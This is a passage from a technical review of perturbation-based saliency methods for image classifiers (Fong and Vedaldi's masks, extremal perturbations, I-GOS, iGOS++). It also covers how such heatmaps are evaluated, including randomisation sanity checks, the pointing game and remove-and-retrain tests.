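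The straight path fades in outlines and fine texture at the same rate, and networks are very sensitive to fine patterns. In *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) split the difference between the image and the reference image into components and introduce the largest first, which usually means coarse structure appears before detail. This produces a cleaner heatmap, but Kim and colleagues stress that their mathematical argument for the path does not establish that the heatmap is faithful.

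### Searching for a mask

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, look for the smallest region whose removal stops the classifier from recognising the object. A mask $m$ gives every pixel a value from 0 to 1, and the masked picture is a blend of the image and the reference image:

$$\Phi(I, m) = m \odot I + (1 - m) \odot \tilde I$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplication pixel by pixel. A value of 1 keeps a pixel, 0 replaces it with the reference image's pixel, and 0.3 mixes 30% of the original with 70% of the reference. Since the removed pixels are the important ones, the heatmap is $1 - m$. Fong and Vedaldi tried a constant colour, noise and blur for the reference image, and used blur by default. Their printed formula for blurring uses the opposite convention, with the strongest blur at 1, but their objective follows the convention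 given here.

The best mask is the one that minimises the sum of three terms:

$$f_c\big(\Phi(I, m)\big) + \lambda_1 \sum_i (1 - m_i) + \lambda_2 \sum_i |\nabla m_i|^{\beta}$$

The first term is the target score of the masked picture. The second is a size penalty, which grows with the amount removed. The third is a smoothness penalty on differences between neighbouring mask values, where $\beta$ sets how heavily large differences count.

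Suppose an image has a class probability of 0.9. Removing 20 cells lowers it to 0.10, and removing 40 lowers it to 0.05. Ignoring the smoothness term, if $\lambda_1$ is 0.01, the loss is $0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30$ for the small mask and $0.05 + 0.40 = 0.45$ for the large one, so the small mask has the lower loss. If $\lambda_1$ is 0.001, the losses are 0.12 and 0.09, so the large mask has the lower loss.

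Fong and Vedaldi find the mask by gradient descent, usually in 300 steps. Each step computes how the objective would change with each mask value, then adjusts all the values slightly to lower the objective. The network itself does not change.

The mask's advantage over a gradient heatmap is that it can be tested directly. For a picture labelled "chocolate sauce", the mask removed a spoon rather than the jar of sauce. Fong and Vedaldi then blurred each by hand, and blurring the spoon lowered the probability more than blurring the jar. They suspect that ImageNet's pictures of chocolate sauce contain more spoons than jars. For a picture of a truck, another method's heatmap highlighted the rear bumper, but blurring the bumper raised the probability of "truck" from 0.717 to 0.850.

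### Local optima and adversarial masks

Gradient descent can stop at a local optimum, a mask that no small change improves although a very different mask would be better. For example, a photograph might show two dogs, either of which is enough for the label "dog". If $m_1$ and $m_2$ are the visible fractions of the two dogs, the score might be $\min(1, m_1 + m_2)$. When both dogs are fully visible, hiding a little of either doesn't change the score, so the score's gradient is zero. The size penalty is lowest when nothing is hidden, so the search never leaves its starting point.

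Adversarial masks are more troublesome because they achieve a low objective value without covering the evidence. Neural networks are vulnerable to adversarial examples, images with small, carefully designed changes that cause a wrong prediction. A mask with thousands of free values can produce such changes. *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers* (Dabkowski and Gal, 2017) shows a mask that is almost invisible on a photograph of a tabby cat but stops the classifier from recognising the cat. In one of Fong and Vedaldi's examples, the mask added fine swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it left a pole visible and added sharp artifacts to the sky.

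Fong and Vedaldi took several steps to make such masks less likely. Blur creates fewer sharp edges than a constant colour or noise. The smoothness penalty discourages fine patterns, and so does optimising a coarse grid of 28 by 28 values and enlarging it. They also shifted the mask by a few random pixels during the search, so that it could not depend on exact alignment with the picture. To check the finished masks, they turned them into simple shapes with hard edges and applied them to 5,000 images with each of the three fillings. The class probability fell quickly with every filling, which would be unlikely if the masks had relied on fine patterns in the blur.

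However, smooth masks locate the relevant region only roughly and can't separate a fine pattern from irrelevant ones beside it, according to *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation* (2022). The paper proposes ShearletX, which applies the mask to a representation of the image as directional patterns at several scales. It also introduces a test for artifacts that measures how many edges in the masked image are absent from the original.

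### Fixing the area in advance

The size penalty creates a further problem, visible in the example with 20 and 40 cells. The choice between the two masks depended on $\lambda_1$, and nothing about the classifier says what $\lambda_1$ should be. Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi (2019), in *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks*, therefore fix the area and optimise only the score. For a chosen fraction $a$ of the image, they look for the smooth mask of that size that keeps the score as high as possible:

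$$m_a = \arg\max_{m}\; f_c\big(\Phi(I, m)\big) \quad \text{with area } a$$

This version keeps the important region and blurs the rest, so the heatmap is the mask itself.

To hold the area fixed, the method sorts the mask values from lowest to highest and compares the sorted list with a target list of zeros followed by ones. With four cells and an area of $a = 0.25$, the target is (0, 0, 0, 1). A mask with sorted values (0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9) has a squared distance of 0.06 from the target. A mask with 0.25 in every cell has the same total as the target, but its squared distance is 0.75. A heavy penalty on this distance therefore enforces the area and also pushes each value towards 0 or 1. The penalty has its own weight, but this can be as large as the computer's arithmetic allows, because the penalty serves only to enforce the area.

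The mask is smooth because each value in a coarse grid spreads over its surroundings with a fixed falloff, and each pixel takes roughly the largest of the values that reach it. This keeps a small patch of ones intact and softens only its border, whereas ordinary blurring would fade the whole patch.

Repeating the search for areas from 5% to 80% of the image gives the smallest area that keeps the original score. Fong and colleagues call the mask with this area an extremal perturbation. About 15% of one porcupine photograph scored higher than the whole photograph. Below the extremal area, the score rose with every increase in area for 98.45% of ImageNet validation images.

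The method needs a separate search of 1,600 steps for each area. It also still needs some tuning, as Singh and Namboodiri (2024) point out in *Saliency as a Schedule*, because the range of areas has to suit the objects in the dataset. Fong and colleagues themselves used smaller areas for a dataset with smaller objects. When they tested whether the peak of the heatmap fell on the labelled object, their method and Grad-CAM had similar scores. On PASCAL VOC photographs, their method scored 88.0% and Grad-CAM 86.6% with VGG-16, and 88.9% and 90.4% respectively with ResNet-50. This test measures plausibility, so it doesn't settle which method is more faithful.

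### Integrated gradients as a direction for the search

I-GOS, introduced by Qi, Khorram and Li (2020) in *Visualizing Deep Networks by Optimizing with Integrated Gradients*, keeps the penalties of the 2017 objective but changes how the search moves. The score is already known to be close to its minimum when the mask is 0 everywhere, because the picture is then the reference image. Only the size penalty rules this solution out. Qi, Khorram and Li therefore expected the search to do better if it moved towards the reference image, with the penalties limiting how far it went, than if it followed the slope at the current mask.

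The search begins with a mask of ones, and each iteration starts by computing the direction. Qi and colleagues enlarge the mask to the size of the image and scale it down to $1/S, 2/S, \ldots, 1$ times its current values, with $S$ usually 20. This gives a series of pictures from nearly the reference image to the current masked picture. They add fresh random noise to the original image for each one, run the classifier, and average the gradients with respect to the mask:

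$$\nabla^{\mathrm{IG}} f_c(m) = \frac{1}{S} \sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{\partial}{\partial m}\, f_c\Big(\Phi\big(I + n_s,\; \tfrac{s}{S}\,\mathrm{up}(m)\big)\Big)$$

Here $n_s$ is the noise and $\mathrm{up}(m)$ is the enlarged mask. The noise makes the mask less likely to overfit the exact pixel values of one picture. Adding the ordinary gradients of the size and smoothness penalties gives the total direction, $TG$.

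The next part is a line search, which decides how far to move. It tries a large step $\alpha$ first and clips the new mask values to between 0 and 1. It accepts the step if the full objective $F$ falls by enough:

$$F(m - \alpha\, TG) - F(m) \le -\alpha \beta\, \|TG\|^2$$

The constant $\beta$, unrelated to the exponent in the smoothness penalty, is 0.0001, so even a very small improvement is enough. If the step fails, the line search shrinks it by a fixed factor and tries again, down to a minimum size that it accepts regardless. Testing a step needs only a forward pass, while a new direction needs 20 backward passes, so it makes sense to look for a good step size along each direction before computing another.

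The two dogs show why both parts matter. Near the reference image, both dogs are faint and the score depends on each of them, so the averaged gradient is positive for both and the search hides both at once. A small step would still fail, so the search has to try a large one. With a size penalty of 0.05 per dog, the objective starts at 1. Reducing both mask values to 0.9 raises it to 1.01, while reducing both to 0.2 lowers it to $0.4 + 0.08 = 0.48$.

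Using the integrated gradient doesn't guarantee finding the best mask. Qi and colleagues prove that if the score is a quadratic function with its minimum at the reference image, the integrated gradient is a multiple of the ordinary one and offers no new direction. They can't prove that the search converges in general, though they never saw it diverge. Singh and Namboodiri object that scaling down the whole mask blurs the entire picture, and that the path stops at the current mask instead of continuing to the full image. Their alternative optimises an ordering of the pixels across masks of every size, but they don't compare it numerically with I-GOS.

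### How I-GOS performed

Qi and colleagues ran the deletion and insertion tests on 5,000 ImageNet photographs. They used the same heavily blurred reference image for both tests, so a random ranking would score about zero in the last column.

| Classifier and heatmap size | Method | Deletion | Insertion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19, 14 × 14 | Fong and Vedaldi's mask | 0.1753 | 0.5647 | 0.3894 |
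| | Grad-CAM | 0.1527 | 0.5938 | 0.4411 |
| | I-GOS | 0.1213 | 0.6387 | 0.5174 |
| ResNet-50, 7 × 7 | Fong and Vedaldi's mask | 0.2259 | 0.6003 | 0.3744 |
| | Grad-CAM | 0.1675 | 0.6521 | 0.4846 |
| | I-GOS | 0.1607 | 0.6632 | 0.5025 |
| ResNet-50, 224 × 224 | Integrated gradients | 0.0907 | 0.2921 | 0.2014 |
| | RISE | 0.1196 | 0.5637 | 0.4441 |
| | Fong and Vedaldi's mask | 0.0468 | 0.4962 | 0.4494 |
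| | I-GOS | 0.0420 | 0.5846 | 0.5426 |

I-GOS had the best scores throughout, but its lead over Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 was small. Its clearer advantage there is that it also works at finer resolutions, which helps with thin objects such as the legs of a daddy longlegs. Both mask methods are optimised to lower the classifier's score by removing pixels, so the deletion scores overstate how good they are, and the insertion scores are better evidence.

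Insertion scores are also the only scores here that expose adversarial masks. When Qi and colleagues dropped the smoothness penalty on VGG-19 at full resolution, the deletion score improved slightly, from 0.0336 to 0.0308, but the insertion score fell from 0.5246 to 0.3712. The masks were breaking the prediction more effectively while capturing less of the evidence for it. Leaving out the noise lowered the insertion score to 0.4194. At 28 by 28 the noise made little difference, probably because a coarse mask has less room for fine patterns.

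The most direct evidence on whether I-GOS avoids poor local optima is the value of the objective. With the same penalty weights, I-GOS reached lower values than Fong and Vedaldi's search at all three settings tested, for example 0.374 against 0.486. It is less clear how much of this improvement comes from the integrated gradient. Replacing the line search with a fixed step lowered the insertion score only to 0.5024, but no published variant replaced only the integrated gradient with an ordinary one.

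I-GOS was also faster than Fong and Vedaldi's mask search. It needed about 13 iterations and 6 seconds per image to produce full-resolution heatmaps for ResNet-50, compared with 17 seconds for their method and 62 for RISE. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients took less than a second.

The method usually works badly when the classifier is wrong or gives the class a probability below 0.01. In one such failure, the search found an adversarial mask, and the insertion curve stayed flat until almost every pixel had been restored. The objective lacks a term, added in iGOS++, for whether the highlighted region alone is enough to produce the prediction.

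## iGOS++: optimising for removal and preservation together

A tiger beetle has long, thin legs, and covering a few points on them can stop a classifier from recognising it. Khorram, Lawson and Li (2021), in *iGOS++*, ran I-GOS on a photograph of one and got a heatmap of scattered dots. When they revealed only the 6% of pixels that the heatmap ranked highest and blurred the rest, the classifier's confidence in "tiger beetle" was 1.4%, according to their poster. The dots marked places where hiding pixels easily disrupted recognition, but revealing them alone was not enough for the classifier to recognise the beetle. Revealing the same share of pixels from an iGOS++ heatmap, which covered whole legs, gave 99.2% confidence.

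A simplified beetle example shows how a removal objective leads to such dots. Suppose the classifier gives a score of 1 if all three segments of a leg are visible and 0 otherwise, and the search minimises this score plus a size penalty of 0.1 per marked segment. Removing one segment lowers the score to 0, for a total of 0.1. Removing all three also gives a score of 0, but the total is 0.3, so the search marks only one segment.

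iGOS++ also subtracts the score of a picture that shows only the marked segments. With one segment marked, that score is 0 and the total stays at 0.1. With all three marked, the score is 1 and the total falls to $0 - 1 + 0.3 = -0.7$, so minimising the total favours marking the whole leg.

### Two masks and their product

iGOS++ searches for a deletion mask $m_x$ and an insertion mask $m_y$. In both masks a value of 0 marks a pixel as important and 1 leaves it unmarked. Multiplying them pixel by pixel gives a third mask, $m_{xy} = m_x \odot m_y$, and the heatmap is $1 - m_{xy}$. The search minimises

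$$f_c\big(\Phi(I, m_x)\big) - f_c\big(\Phi(I, 1 - m_y)\big) + f_c\big(\Phi(I, m_{xy})\big) - f_c\big(\Phi(I, 1 - m_{xy})\big) + g(m_{xy})$$

where $\Phi$ blends the image with the reference image as before, and $g$ contains the penalties on size and roughness.

The first term is the score after removing the pixels that $m_x$ marks, which should be low. The second is the score when only the pixels that $m_y$ marks are visible, which should be high, so it has a minus sign. The third and fourth terms apply both requirements to the pixels marked by the product of the two masks.

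If the masks contain only zeros and ones, the product marks every pixel that either mask marks. For the simplified leg, $m_x$ needs to mark only one segment but $m_y$ has to mark all three, so the product marks all three. In a photograph of two dogs, where either dog is enough for the label "dog", $m_y$ needs to mark only one dog to preserve the prediction, but $m_x$ has to mark both to remove it, so the product marks both. In each example the combined region passes both tests. With intermediate values the product strengthens the marking, since two values of 0.5 multiply to 0.25.

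Without the size penalty, marking the entire picture would satisfy all four score terms, because removing everything leaves the reference image and preserving everything leaves the original. The penalties apply only to the product of the two masks, which Khorram and colleagues found sufficient.

### How the search moves

As in I-GOS, integrated gradients replace the ordinary gradients of the score terms. For removal, the path still runs from the masked picture towards the reference image, where the score is lowest. Preservation needs a path in the other direction, from the picture that shows only the marked pixels towards the full image:

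$$-\frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \frac{\partial}{\partial m}\, f_c\Big(\Phi\big(I,\; 1 - \tfrac{s}{S}\,m\big)\Big)$$

As $s/S$ shrinks, the mask inside $\Phi$ approaches 1 everywhere, which gives the full image. The total gradient is the sum of the integrated gradients of the four terms and the ordinary gradient of the penalties. The method adds random noise to the images along the path, but only for the two terms that use $m_x$ and $m_y$ separately.

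In its line search, I-GOS accepts a step if the objective falls by enough at the new mask. Khorram and colleagues point out that following an integrated gradient amounts to improving a series of scaled-down masks at once, so iGOS++ compares the sum of the objective over all the scaled masks before and after the step. Each trial step therefore takes much more computation, because it evaluates the objective for every scaled mask instead of just one.

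### Smoothness that follows the picture

An ordinary smoothness penalty charges the same for a change in the mask wherever it occurs. That is awkward for a thin leg, where the mask has to change sharply at both edges but should stay constant along the leg. Bilateral total variation makes the charge depend on the picture:

$$\mathrm{BTV}(m) = \sum_{u} e^{-\nabla I(u)^2/\sigma^2}\, \|\nabla m(u)\|_\beta^\beta$$

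Here $\nabla I(u)$ is the change in the image at pixel $u$, $\nabla m(u)$ is the change in the mask, and $\sigma$ sets how quickly the penalty falls as the image changes. The exponential is 1 in a uniform area, where the full penalty applies, and close to 0 at an edge in the image, where the mask can change with almost no penalty.

Khorram and colleagues set $\sigma$ to 0.01, so an image change of 0.01 reduces the weight to 0.37, and a change of 0.03 reduces it to about 0.0001. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these are very small differences in colour, so the penalty acts mainly in areas that are nearly uniform. For the tiger beetle, this penalty kept the heatmap on the insect, while the ordinary penalty left it scattered. The ordinary penalty appears only in this visual comparison, so it isn't clear how much making the penalty depend on the image improves the scores.

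### Results on ImageNet

Khorram and colleagues ran the deletion and insertion tests on 5,000 ImageNet photographs, again with a heavily blurred reference image for both.

| Classifier and heatmap size | Method | Deletion | Insertion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, 7 × 7 | Grad-CAM | 0.1675 | 0.6521 | 0.4846 |
| | I-GOS | 0.1607 | 0.6632 | 0.5025 |
| | iGOS++ | 0.1810 | 0.7332 | 0.5522 |
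| ResNet-50, 28 × 28 | I-GOS | 0.1059 | 0.5986 | 0.4927 |
| | iGOS++ | 0.0929 | 0.7284 | 0.6355 |
| ResNet-50, 224 × 224 | I-GOS | 0.0420 | 0.5846 | 0.5426 |
| | iGOS++ | 0.0328 | 0.7261 | 0.6933 |
| VGG-19, 224 × 224 | I-GOS | 0.0336 | 0.5246 | 0.4910 |
| | iGOS++ | 0.0344 | 0.6537 | 0.6193 |

The main improvement is in insertion, and it is largest for fine heatmaps. On ResNet-50, going from 7 by 7 cells to full resolution lowers the insertion score of I-GOS by 0.079 but that of iGOS++ by only 0.007. The paper's claim that iGOS++ is superior at every resolution doesn't hold for deletion. At 7 by 7 it did worse than both Grad-CAM and I-GOS, and on VGG-19 at full resolution it was marginally behind I-GOS.

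These scores are also biased more towards iGOS++ than towards I-GOS, because iGOS++ optimises for preservation as well as removal, using the same kind of blurred picture as the tests.

A comparison by other researchers is less favourable to iGOS++. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) tested ten methods, including its own, on two vision transformers. Its method, SEAMS, searches for a small region that preserves the output. The researchers removed the least important pixels and filled the gaps with an average colour, so a higher score is better. iGOS++ scored 59.3 and 65.3 on the two models, behind SEAMS (68.1 and 71.6) but ahead of most of the others.

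They then kept only the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest by noisy interpolation, which looks more natural than a constant colour. The average probability of the class was 42.8% and 45.1% for iGOS++, compared with 51.0% and 49.6% for plain integrated gradients and 74.2% and 76.3% for SEAMS. The test favours SEAMS because it is close to what SEAMS optimises, but that doesn't explain why integrated gradients beat iGOS++. One possible reason is that regions found against a blurred background are less sufficient against a different one.

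Khorram and colleagues argue that a mask satisfying both criteria is unlikely to be adversarial, but evidence from a related method makes this less certain. In *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, Zhang and McMillan (2025) optimised the insertion curve directly and got the highest insertion scores in their comparison. They then switched off the internal channels that mattered most for the original prediction, enough to halve its probability, and repeated the insertion test. On convolutional networks, the heatmaps kept about 80% of their insertion score, so most of the score didn't depend on the features behind the original prediction. Their search had no removal term or smoothness penalty, so iGOS++ may be less vulnerable, but a high insertion score can't rule the problem out.

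### What each part contributes

Khorram and colleagues also removed or replaced parts of the method, using ResNet-50:

| Version | Deletion, 28 × 28 | Insertion, 28 × 28 | Deletion, 224 × 224 | Insertion, 224 × 224 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-GOS (removal only) | 0.1059 | 0.5986 | 0.0420 | 0.5846 |
| Preservation only | 0.1321 | 0.7231 | 0.0760 | 0.6192 |
| Both terms on one mask | 0.2037 | 0.5103 | 0.0322 | 0.6175 |
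| iGOS++ without noise | 0.0904 | 0.7108 | 0.0490 | 0.5943 |
| iGOS++ with a fixed step | 0.1052 | 0.7060 | 0.0332 | 0.5695 |
| iGOS++ without bilateral total variation | 0.0813 | 0.6825 | 0.0245 | 0.6742 |
| Full iGOS++ | 0.0929 | 0.7284 | 0.0328 | 0.7261 |

The most surprising result is in the third row, which shows the obvious way to extend I-GOS: keep one mask and add a preservation term to its objective. At 28 by 28, this was worse on both deletion and insertion than optimising either term alone. At full resolution it did reasonably well, matching the full method on deletion and the preservation-only version on insertion.

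The fault at 28 by 28 seems to lie in the search rather than in the objective. Over 500 images, Khorram and colleagues compared the final value of the combined removal and preservation objective, which the single-mask version optimises directly. iGOS++ reached a lower value at all four penalty settings, for example −0.649 against −0.374. A better mask therefore existed by the single-mask version's own standard, but the search failed to find it. Khorram and colleagues attribute this to saddle points, places where the pulls of the two terms cancel out. (Xing and colleagues nevertheless use a single mask in their adaptation to vision-language models.)

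At full resolution, the deletion mask alone scored 0.027 for deletion but only 0.501 for insertion, while the insertion mask alone scored 0.059 and 0.718. The insertion mask also tends to be smoother and more compact than the deletion mask, which is often scattered. The product of the two masks kept most of the deletion mask's advantage in deletion score and had a slightly better insertion score than the insertion mask alone.

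At 28 by 28, the insertion score stayed well above the I-GOS level when any one of the last three parts was missing, so the new objective probably accounts for most of the gain. The gain depended more on these parts at full resolution, where the insertion score fell almost to the I-GOS level without noise and below it with a fixed step. Dropping bilateral total variation improved the deletion score but lowered the insertion score at both resolutions, as dropping the smoothness penalty did for I-GOS.

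Like I-GOS, iGOS++ can still produce an adversarial mask when the classifier is wrong or unsure. The preservation term favours a small region that is sufficient for the prediction, but there may be no such region. This is probably also why the insertion curve rose only near the end for images that the researchers had altered to make the classifier predict a Persian cat, since the alterations are spread over the whole picture.

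### Cost and settings

On a GTX 1080 Ti, a graphics card from 2017, iGOS++ took 16.7 seconds per image at 28 by 28 and 12.3 seconds at full resolution. An improved implementation of I-GOS took 1.5 seconds at either size. Khorram and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the line search. iGOS++ is still much faster than RISE.

Khorram and colleagues set the size penalty $\lambda_1$ to 10 at full resolution and 1 for coarser masks, the smoothness penalty $\lambda_2$ to 20 throughout, and $\beta$ to 2. They used these values for every classifier and dataset in the paper, from ImageNet photographs to X-rays, so a user may not need to tune them for each new classifier.

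### A letter on chest X-rays

The X-ray classifier that Li describes is a good test of whether fine heatmaps are worth the extra time. Khorram and colleagues trained it on COVIDx, a public set of 13,786 training images and 1,572 validation images of healthy people, pneumonia patients and COVID-19 patients. For some COVID-19 patients, the 32-by-32-cell heatmaps from iGOS++ highlighted a printed letter "R". Grad-CAM's 8-by-8-cell heatmaps were too coarse to single out the letter.

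In one case, restoring the top 6% of pixels to a blurred image was enough for the classifier to predict COVID-19 with 43% confidence, the highest of the three classes. Most of those pixels lay around the letter. In other examples, blurring about 12% of the pixels in the original image changed the prediction to another class.

Khorram and colleagues then tested the letters without using the heatmap. They fully blurred a few X-rays, which the classifier then labelled "normal", and restored only the areas where a text detector had found characters. With those areas restored, the classifier labelled all of them COVID-19, including those of pneumonia patients. This is stronger evidence than the heatmaps because the text detector chose the areas independently of the classifier.

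To fix the fault, the researchers erased the detected characters from the training and validation images, filled the gaps from the surroundings and trained the classifier again. Recall, the share of actual cases that the classifier finds, rose from 91.85% to 94.49%, and accuracy rose from 95.19% to 95.93%. Precision, the share of reported cases that are real, barely changed, from 95.75% to 95.70%, although the paper's abstract says it improved significantly. The gains are modest, and because the validation images came from the same collection as the training images, the results don't show how the classifier would perform in a new hospital.

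DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found the same kind of fault in classifiers they had trained. Letters on an X-ray often mark the patient's left or right side, and their style differed between the sources of the positive and negative images. Swapping these markers between a positive and a negative image changed the predicted odds of COVID-19 more than swapping random patches of the same size. The classifiers also lost half their predictive performance on images from other hospitals.

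Erasing the letters would not have removed every such shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues found that their classifiers also relied on the position of the patient's shoulders. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* reports that positive and negative images in COVIDx differ in sharpness and contrast. A heatmap is poorly suited to finding this kind of shortcut because sharpness is a property of the whole image.

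### Object detectors and several heatmaps

An object detector draws a labelled box around each object it finds. Masking the picture can change which boxes the detector proposes, so there may be no matching box left to score. Jiang, Khorram and Li solve this in *Diverse Explanations for Object Detectors with Nesterov-Accelerated iGOS++* (2023) by holding the original box fixed and using its class score as the target score. Fixed-answer scoring similarly holds the original sentence fixed and scores it.

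They also replace the expensive line search with Nesterov's accelerated gradient. This method takes a step of fixed size and then moves a little further in the direction of recent progress:

$$\omega_{k+1} = m_k - \alpha\, TG(m_k), \qquad m_{k+1} = \omega_{k+1} + \frac{k}{k+3}\,(\omega_{k+1} - \omega_k)$$

Here $m_k$ is the mask after $k$ steps, $TG$ is the total gradient and $\alpha$ is the step size. On Mask R-CNN, a widely used detector, Nesterov's method cut the time for a 16 by 16 heatmap from 146 to 62 seconds per image and slightly improved both the deletion and insertion scores. D-RISE, a version of RISE for detectors, took 220 seconds and scored worse on both deletion (0.642 compared with 0.558) and insertion (0.632 compared with 0.676). Adam, a popular alternative for training networks, was as fast as Nesterov's method but left scattered noise in the heatmaps.

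The detector version needs different settings. The example command for detectors in the official code, *Integrated-Gradient Optimized Saliency Maps (iGOS++/I-GOS)*, uses a size penalty of 0.1 and 5 iterations, compared with a penalty of 10 and 20 iterations for classifiers.

Another change handles pictures with more than one sufficient region. Li reports that a search over 7-by-7 grids found several such regions in about 30% of ImageNet photographs, each keeping at least 90% of the original confidence and sharing at most one cell with the others. For these pictures, a single heatmap can mislead users into thinking that the classifier depends on one particular region. Jiang and colleagues therefore run the search from four starting masks, each with nonzero values in a different quarter of the picture. For one picture of an elephant, the searches found different parts of the animal that each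 gave a confidence above 80%.

Keeping the best of the four heatmaps raised the insertion score at 16 by 16 from 0.676 to 0.695. However, Jiang and colleagues chose the best by its insertion score minus its deletion score, so some improvement was inevitable. The four searches also take 248 seconds per image.

The heatmaps revealed some faults that the boxes alone did not show. In one crowded photograph, the detector drew a correct box around a person, but the heatmap highlighted one person's head and another's feet.

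## How heatmaps of classifiers are tested, and where the tests fail

No one knows in advance which pixels a trained network relies on, so there is no correct heatmap to compare a new one with. Researchers therefore test heatmaps indirectly, and a method can do well on one test and badly on another.

### Randomising the network

A heatmap that explains a trained network should change if the network loses what it has learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replaced the weights of Inception-v3 with random ones, starting at the output and working down through 17 blocks of layers. After each step they compared the new heatmap with the original. They also shuffled the labels of small training sets and trained networks to memorise more than 95% of the shuffled labels. Such a network can only guess on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from those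 of a network trained on the true labels.

Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backprop, an older method that discards negative gradients during backpropagation, failed. Its heatmaps hardly changed even when every layer was random. Guided Grad-CAM, which gets its fine detail from Guided Backprop, failed too. Both methods produce heatmaps that resemble the output of an edge detector, which marks sharp transitions in a picture without using a trained network. These heatmaps look convincing because people expect the evidence for an object to lie along its outline.

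Whether integrated gradients passes the randomisation test depends on how the heatmaps are compared. When Adebayo and colleagues randomised several blocks of the network, the bird in one test picture remained recognisable in the heatmap, and the ranking of pixels by absolute value stayed similar. But when they kept the signs, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers. With a black reference image, black pixels get a score of zero whatever the network computes, so the outline of the picture shows through even when the gradients are random.

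Whether Grad-CAM passes also depends on the measure. Measured by structural similarity (SSIM), which scores how alike two images look, its heatmaps for Inception-v3 stayed about as close to the originals as those of the two methods that failed.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, argue that the test should not be used to rank methods. One factor in the SSIM of two heatmaps $A$ and $B$ is

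$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C}$$

where $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are the variances within a patch, $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance and $C$ is a small constant. If a method produces pure noise, the covariance is about zero, so the similarity is close to zero as well. Noise therefore gets an almost perfect result. Plain gradients of deep networks look a lot like noise, which may be part of the reason they do well.

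A faithful heatmap can also stay much the same when layers are randomised. Randomising the layers near the output leaves the lower layers intact, and if these don't respond to a patch of grass, no later layer can make the grass matter. Some networks also have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past it unchanged. When Binder and colleagues randomised single layers of one such network, ResNet-34, the category scores before and after were clearly correlated. In their occlusion tests, Guided Backprop did substantially better than plain gradients and integrated gradients, the reverse of their ranking in the randomisation test. A heatmap that stays the same after every layer is randomised is still suspect, but a large change is weak evidence of faithfulness.

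Daroya and colleagues consider random weights too artificial, so they compare heatmaps from successive stages of ordinary training instead. They also require that the heatmap stay the same when altering the image leaves the prediction unchanged, which a heatmap of pure noise would fail to do.

Khorram and colleagues ran both randomisation tests on iGOS++. Once the weights are random, the score for the original category is close to zero, so removing or preserving any region barely changes it. The mask stays near its starting value of 1 everywhere, and the heatmap is blank. This counts as a pass, but so would the result of almost any method that optimises the score, even if its masks were poor on the intact network. The ResNet-34 result also casts doubt on their assumption that randomising even one layer brings the score close to zero.

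Their label test is more demanding, because a network that has memorised random labels can still make confident predictions. They trained a small network on Fashion-MNIST, which contains small pictures of clothing, once with true labels and once with random ones. The heatmaps from the two versions looked clearly different, but the evidence is a figure with a few examples.

### The pointing game

The pointing game, which Fong and colleagues used to compare their masks with Grad-CAM, measures how often the highest point of a heatmap falls on the labelled object. It takes little compute, but it measures plausibility. A method that always put its peak in the centre of the picture would do well on photographs of centred objects without using the network at all. But the heatmaps that exposed the printed letters on chest X-rays would count as misses.

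Khorram and colleagues rejected the pointing game for iGOS++ partly because it rewards heatmaps for locating the labelled object even when the classifier is wrong. If a network classifies a photo of a dog as a ball because of a ball in the photo, a faithful heatmap will miss the dog. They also point out that Excitation Backprop, another older method, gets excellent pointing scores despite suffering badly from the faults that the randomisation tests exposed.

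### Removing pixels and retraining

When confidence falls after some pixels are removed, the network may have lost evidence, or it may not have been trained on images with missing pixels. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, tried to separate these causes with a test called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". They replaced the highest-ranked pixels in every training and test image with the average colour, then trained a new network from scratch on the altered images. If accuracy still falls sharply, the removed pixels must have contained information that the rest of the image lacks.

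Retraining greatly affects a classifier's accuracy when pixels are removed at random. ResNet-50 classified 76.68% of intact ImageNet photographs correctly. With a random 90% of pixels removed, the original network's accuracy fell to 0.5%, but a network retrained on such images reached 63.53%.

Plain gradients, integrated gradients and Guided Backprop did no better than a random ranking, and often worse. Taking the mean square or the variance of the gradients over noisy copies of the image did far better. Hooker and colleagues did not test Grad-CAM. Grad-CAM was among the best methods in *Improving Feature Attribution through Input-specific Network Pruning* (2019), which used CIFAR-10, a set of tiny photographs, because the comparison required 120 training runs. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) also used CIFAR-10 and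 found that Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations, the fixed-area masks of Fong and colleagues, did slightly better than its own method. With integrated gradients, accuracy did not fall until 70% of the pixels were removed.

Smoothness may explain part of this success. Smoothing the 2021 paper's own heatmaps closed the gap to Grad-CAM and extremal perturbations. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) tested this more widely by blurring heatmaps before removing the pixels. Blurring a finished heatmap cannot add information about the network, yet it improved the result in 74 of 81 comparisons with one filter and 76 of 81 with another. The figures were 76 and 78 for ROAD, a variant designed to stop the shape of the removed region from revealing the category.

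A connected hole destroys more information than scattered missing pixels, because a network can estimate an isolated pixel from its neighbours. On photographs of birds, a retrained network had 62% accuracy after a random 90% of pixels were removed, but 5.3% after the removal of a single random rectangle of the same area. Neither choice uses information about the network, yet the rectangle looks like a far better explanation. Blurring Grad-CAM's heatmaps, which are already coarse, had no consistent effect.

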